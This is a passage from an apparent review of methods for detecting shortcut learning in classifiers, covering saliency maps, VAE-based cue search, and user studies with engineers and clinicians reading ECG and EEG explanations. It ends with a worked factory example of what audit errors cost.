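The auditor must label the attribute and have enough data to train a balanced model. With such labels, the worst-group accuracy of 21% already shows that something is wrong, so OSCAR is mainly useful for locating the cue. The inputs must also be aligned in time. The force curves of a press would be suitable, with machine speed as the attribute, because every stroke has the same phases, but wrist recordings from daily life would not, because the tenth second of one recording doesn't correspond to the tenth second of another.

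### Looking for cues in the data

The search can also start from the training data, without any model to audit. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, train a generative network that compresses each input to 10 or 32 numbers and rebuilds the input from them. The training encourages each number to represent a separate property, such as brightness or position. A number whose values differ strongly between the classes may represent a cue.

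They measure this difference with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that the values of one class would have to move to match those of the other. Suppose one number is the length of the silence at the start of a recording. If it is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 seconds in three genuine recordings and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 seconds in three fake ones, the distance is 0.4 seconds. They also train a linear classifier on all the numbers and check which get the largest weights.

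A person then has to find out what the number means. The network varies that number while keeping the other numbers fixed and rebuilds the input each time, so the person can see what changes.

One of the six datasets was ASVspoof, a collection of genuine and fake speech, which the researchers turned into spectrograms (pictures of the frequencies at each moment). The silence at the start of the recordings ranked second of 32 numbers on both measures. A saliency map might miss this cue, because a silent stretch contains little to highlight and its length is not a property of any single moment.

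In a set of lemon photographs, the method found that close-ups tended to show bad lemons, a cue the researchers believe nobody had reported before. In a set of faces, it identified gender as a cue for the label. Saliency maps of the same faces highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, which didn't make the role of gender obvious.

The cue was among the top three numbers in all six datasets, so Müller and colleagues conclude that a person needs to check only three. But they knew at least four of the cues beforehand, and a known cue is easier to recognise in a rebuilt image. The method is also sensitive to its settings, and the network may lose a weak cue, such as a faint hum, when it compresses the recording.

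The auditor still has to measure the flip rate. For the silence, that would mean lengthening or trimming it and checking whether the model's predictions change.

### What a person still has to recognise

Every one of these methods needs human knowledge at some point, but not always at the same one.

| Method | What the auditor must supply | What a person must recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Map of one recording | A recording that contains the cue | That the marked stretch is irrelevant |
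| Map of influential training data | The training data and a suspicious prediction | That the marked stretch of the training recording is irrelevant |
| Classifier that reads maps | Many models trained with and without the cue | Nothing during the test, but someone must choose the cue beforehand |
| Groups of maps or internal scores | Many recordings of one class | What a group has in common, and whether it is irrelevant |
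| Concept direction | Some recordings with the cue | Which of the highest-scoring recordings really contain it |
| OSCAR | Labels for a suspected attribute, and aligned inputs | Which attribute to suspect, and what the marked region contains |
| Generative network | The training data | What a number represents, and whether it is irrelevant |

Pahde and colleagues want domain experts to check every suspicious group, since an unusual group may reflect a rare but valid sign of disease. Müller and colleagues argue that a person has to be involved, because a model learns only from statistical relations and the data don't show which of those relations make sense for the task.

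When people can't read the signals, as with accelerometer traces, records of how the measurements were made can help. The auditor can check whether the recordings in each group share a sensor, date, site, operator or machine setting, and then look at what distinguishes those recordings. For example, if a group contains 40% of the "faulty" recordings and nearly all of them come from one sensor, the auditor can suspect a shortcut and test for it without understanding the traces.

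An auditor can also search for a shortcut without maps, by training a new classifier on a part of the recordings that should contain no information about the label, such as the quiet second before a machine starts. If the classifier does better than chance on new recordings, that part contains a cue. This method wouldn't find a cue that overlaps with the real signal.

An unsuccessful search is hard to interpret because the auditor doesn't know how likely it was to find a shortcut if one existed. To estimate this, a colleague can secretly add a cue to the training data, retrain the model and hand it over for the same search. If the auditor finds only three of ten such cues, finding nothing in the original model is little reassurance. Finding all ten would be more encouraging, but colleagues tend to add cues that people can think of, and a real shortcut may be harder to imagine.

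## What auditors conclude from maps and what errors cost

A faithful map helps only if the person reading it reaches the right conclusion. Most experiments on whether people do so have used photographs. For time series, researchers have mostly asked experts for their opinions of the explanations and have seldom tested whether they can tell a faulty model from a sound one.

### Rating a model that relies on a shortcut

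Adebayo and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on a shortcut. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and didn't mention them to the other. Participants saw a model's predictions, either alone or with one kind of explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

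| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Shortcut model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Shortcut model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The SmoothGrad maps lowered the shortcut model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. At least half of the users rated it 3 or higher, so they had doubts at worst. A company could easily deploy a model with such ratings, especially if its test accuracy was good. Ratings fell to 2 only among users of concept scores who had been warned, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people who didn't know what to look for.

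That conclusion is fair if the aim is to get bad models rejected, but the maps did have some effect. With SmoothGrad, people rated the shortcut model one point below the sound one, whether or not they had been warned. Without an explanation, they rated the two models equally or preferred the wrong one. The evidence is weaker for warned participants, because their ratings of the shortcut model didn't differ significantly between SmoothGrad and no explanation.

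The concept scores were also less clearly successful than they appear. The two models' ratings differed by one point there too, and the warning lowered both ratings by a point. Warned users therefore rejected the shortcut model, but they no longer recommended the sound one either. A warning can make people suspicious of sound models too, so a test of this kind has to include them.

### When the predictions give the model away

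In an earlier study, Adebayo and colleagues (2020) also asked people to explain their ratings. The 54 participants, most with some machine learning experience, played quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and saliency maps, then rated the model on the same scale.

Four of the five models were faulty. The researchers had randomized the last layer of one faulty model and all the training labels of another, and tested a third on breeds missing from its training data. Participants rejected these three mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Randomizing all the labels made for a much easier case than the flipped-label experiment in the same paper, where only 10% of the labels were wrong.

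The fourth faulty model had learned to recognize each breed by its background, such as a canyon for beagles. Its predictions on pictures with those backgrounds were presumably right, so they didn't reveal the fault. For this model, most participants did cite the map, saying that it didn't highlight the part of the picture they expected. People apparently turn to the map when the predictions look fine, which is the situation an auditor faces when a model has learned a shortcut.

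How well this worked depended on the attribution method. These are the average ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Shortcut | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With Integrated Gradients, participants in the 2020 study slightly preferred the shortcut model. With the other two methods, they were clearly more sceptical of it, and more sceptical than the participants in 2022. A likely reason is that a canyon is easy to recognise as not being part of a dog. Every participant in the 2020 study saw maps, so we don't know how they would have rated the models without maps.

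*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies on saliency maps, gives a similar account of the two studies. It reports that the maps had a real but fairly weak effect in the 2020 study and succeeded only under some conditions in the 2022 study.

Other image studies are less encouraging. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who had seen saliency maps did worse than chance at predicting a network's errors. They were right on 46.9% of false positives and 36.7% of false negatives. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023) found no evidence that maps helped people familiar with machine learning choose the better model. The study didn't test spurious correlations, and its sample was too small to detect a very small benefit.

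### Correcting an anomaly detector by hand

The closest thing to such a study on time series concerns HILAD, a tool for correcting anomaly detectors. Deng, Xuan and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Reliable Framework for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection in Time Series*. It works in four steps:

1. The tool computes a map for each series with CAM, the method from which GradCAM developed, and groups series that have similar shapes and similar maps.
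2. A person looks at a summary of each group and marks the model's attention as "correct" or "spurious".
3. The tool estimates the answer for the remaining groups from their neighbours, and the person checks these estimates.
4. The tool adds random noise to the highlighted steps of "spurious" series and to the other steps of "correct" ones, then retrains the network.

Fifteen graduate students used HILAD on recordings from a Mars rover and on simulated data from a system that removes carbon dioxide from a spacecraft's air. On the rover data, the corrected network had better accuracy, precision, recall and F1 than all the alternatives. One of these alternatives added noise to the same series at random times, so the maps and the students' judgement together contributed to the improvement. On the air data, accuracy, precision and F1 also improved, but recall (the share of anomalies found), which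 often matters most in a fault detector, was no better than with the automatic alternatives.

Deng and colleagues injected no known spurious cue, so they had no right answers to check the students' judgments against, and their study doesn't show that the students could recognize a shortcut. The students were told to look for maps that highlighted normal time steps in an abnormal series. Such a map can come from a shortcut, but also from an unfaithful attribution method, a badly timed label, or a model that legitimately compares the anomaly with the normal readings before it. HILAD adds noise to the highlighted steps in all of these cases.

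Both datasets also came with the true times of the anomalies, so a program could have compared the maps with those times and marked the mismatches. It would have been useful to know whether the students did better than such a program. Deng and colleagues report that the network's maps overlapped more with the anomalies after retraining, but they measured this with CAM, the method that had guided the retraining.

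The students found HILAD more intuitive, transparent and reliable than an automatic version. This is unsurprising, because the automatic version gave them little more than a button for retraining the model.

### Doctors reading heart and brain recordings

Researchers have most often asked doctors to examine the maps. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023) trained a network to infer a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram, which doctors can't do by eye. It was right for 74% of the test recordings. Two physicians examined its GradCAM maps, found no feature of the heartbeat that the maps consistently highlighted, and became less confident in the network.

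This could have been a justified warning or a false alarm. The physicians suspected that the network reacted to noise in poor recordings, while Storås and colleagues mostly blame the attribution method. The experiment included no sanity check or perturbation test that could have supported either view. But the maps did help the physicians form a good hypothesis. Because 93.3% of the women's maps were dark almost throughout, compared with 60% of the men's, they suggested that the network had learned male patterns and called everything else female. An auditor could test this by replacing the highlighted parts of men's recordings with the same parts of women's.

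Pinto, Batista and colleagues (2023) argue in *The goal of explaining black boxes in EEG seizure prediction* that explanations are most useful for raising ideas like this, which researchers can then test. They interviewed ten data scientists and ten clinicians about models that predict epileptic seizures from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. The clinicians saw no pattern in the stretches of EEG that LIME marked as relevant. This is weak evidence against LIME, because the networks beat chance for only 3 of 40 patients and nobody knows what to look for several minutes before a seizure.

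Another explanation showed that one patient's model relied mostly on very fast brain waves. Scalp electrodes don't capture these well, so the clinicians wondered whether the model was detecting muscle twitches. To check, Pinto and colleagues retrained the model on one kind of feature at a time. For one of the two test seizures, slower waves worked about as well as the fast ones, and for the other, most of the predictions followed a similar course. Muscle activity mainly affects the fast waves, so they rejected the suspicion.

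The test shows that a retrained model can work without the muscle twitches, but the original model may still have relied on them, because retraining can change which evidence a model uses. A more direct test would be to add muscle activity to quiet recordings and run the original model on them.

The most impressive figures come from a study of diagnosis, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), in which eight medical professionals classified 100 EEG samples with and without help from a model. Their accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. The model explained its predictions by showing a similar EEG from its training data, not a saliency map. It also showed its predicted probabilities, and no group saw these without the explanation. The participants may therefore have improved simply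 by copying a good model, which would not let them catch its mistakes.

In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) found that experts preferred a newer version of these explanations to existing ones. This finding is useful for designers, but people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them find errors.

Some evidence suggests that highlighting makes doctors more trusting. For *Contrasting Attitudes Towards Current and Future AI Applications for Computerised Interpretation*, Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2024) showed colour-coded electrocardiograms to 23 British clinicians. One said the highlighting "automatically adds weight to whatever conclusion it draws". Most cared little about explanations as long as the model was accurate, and an emergency doctor said, "I actually want to know less." The review *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram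 by Artificial Intelligence* likewise finds that clinicians often treat saliency maps as reassurance after the fact and rarely change a decision because of them.

Researchers also use maps to justify trusting a model. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* presents a network that distinguishes between mechanisms behind a fast heart rhythm. Its maps highlighted the activity of the heart's upper chambers, as expected, and not the QRS complex. The paper cites this as a reason for greater confidence in using the model on patients.

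The agreement is some evidence, because a bias towards tall peaks would have favoured the QRS complex. But all the recordings came from one hospital and one recording system, and the map would look the same if the model were relying on a trace left by that system in the highlighted stretch. Recordings from other hospitals, which the paper recommends, would be much better evidence.

*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026) criticizes the use of subjective judgements of isolated cases to evaluate electrocardiogram explanations. A more informative study would show people saliency maps for time series from sound models and from models with a known shortcut, then count how often they make the right decision. No such study seems to have appeared.

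### What each mistake costs in a factory

There also seem to be no published accounts of what a misleading map cost a factory, but the fault detector from the earlier sections can show how the damage arises. Most of its "faulty" training recordings came from one sensor, which adds a spike at the start of each file. The detector had a flip rate of 0.90, and removing the spike changed 20 of 50 "faulty" predictions.

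Suppose the map highlights a burst of vibration in the middle of the recording, as an engineer expected, so she approves the detector. Its accuracy also looks good because the test recordings came from the same sensors as the training data. Months later, a technician replaces the sensor and the spike disappears. The detector now misses 40% of the faults it would have caught before. If the technician moves the old sensor to a healthy machine, about 90% of that machine's recordings set off an alarm.

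Measuring the flip rate would have prevented this false reassurance, but only if someone had suspected the spike. Even without suspecting it, the engineer could have compared how many faults the detector finds in each sensor's files, which requires only a record of which sensor produced each file.

A false alarm can instead lead an engineer to discard good data. Suppose the map highlights the first second of a sensor's recordings, although the detector doesn't rely on it, and she discards all the recordings from that sensor. If they include 300 of the factory's 500 known faults, the next model has only 200 to learn from. She could have checked first whether changing that second flips the detector's predictions more often than a noise burst of similar size does. If it didn't, she would have had reason to keep the data.

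The engineer might mask the first second instead. This lowers accuracy if the detector uses the quiet start to correct for drift, as the model with the suppressor does. That model was right in all four cases, but it is right in only two when the early reading is set to zero. The flip rate can't show whether the mask is harmful, because the model does respond to the early reading. She should compare accuracy with and without the mask on recordings where the suspected cue is equally common in both classes. If accuracy drops there, the mask has removed something useful.

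Changing labels to match the model is the hardest mistake to notice afterwards. Suppose the factory has 100 recordings of real faults. The detector catches all 60 that contain the spike but only 24 of the 40 that don't. The maps for the 16 missed faults highlight what looks like normal running, so the engineer decides the labels are wrong and changes them to "healthy". The measured detection rate rises from 84% to 100%, although the detector finds no more faults than before. A model trained on the new labels is likely to rely on the spike even more.

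The same can happen with timing. If a fault lasts ten seconds and the map highlights the first seven, cutting the label to seven seconds raises the localization score from 0.70 to 1.00. The label is now three seconds too short, but comparing it with the map again won't reveal the error. Testing the map on artificial events of known length beforehand would have shown whether the saliency normally stops early. For the 16 missed faults, the engineer needed independent evidence, such as the motor's current or the repair log.

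Anyone who reviews labels should also make a judgement before seeing the model's output. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* found that physicians had changed about 30% of the automated readings of 159,630 electrocardiograms. Physicians with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7%, while those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%. The figures don't show who was right, but less experienced reviewers may be too ready to accept a model's output.

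A second reviewer doesn't solve this problem if both have seen the same output. In the study by Barnett and colleagues, agreement between participants rose from 47% to 62% when they had the model's help. This was partly because more of them were right, but people who follow the same model will also agree on its mistakes.

The cost of trusting maps also depends on what they replace. Suppose a company audits 100 detectors, of which 10 rely on a shortcut. Each shortcut that goes into service costs €200,000, and each false alarm costs €10,000. Leaving aside the cost of repairs, the company has three options:

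| Audit | Shortcuts missed | False alarms | Cost of the audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | €0 | €2,000,000 |
| Saliency maps | 5 | 18 | €0 | €1,180,000 |
| Trial with other sensors | 2 | 0 | €500,000 | €900,000 |

With these invented figures, the maps save €820,000 compared with no audit. But if the managers cancel the trial because the maps look fine, they lose €280,000.
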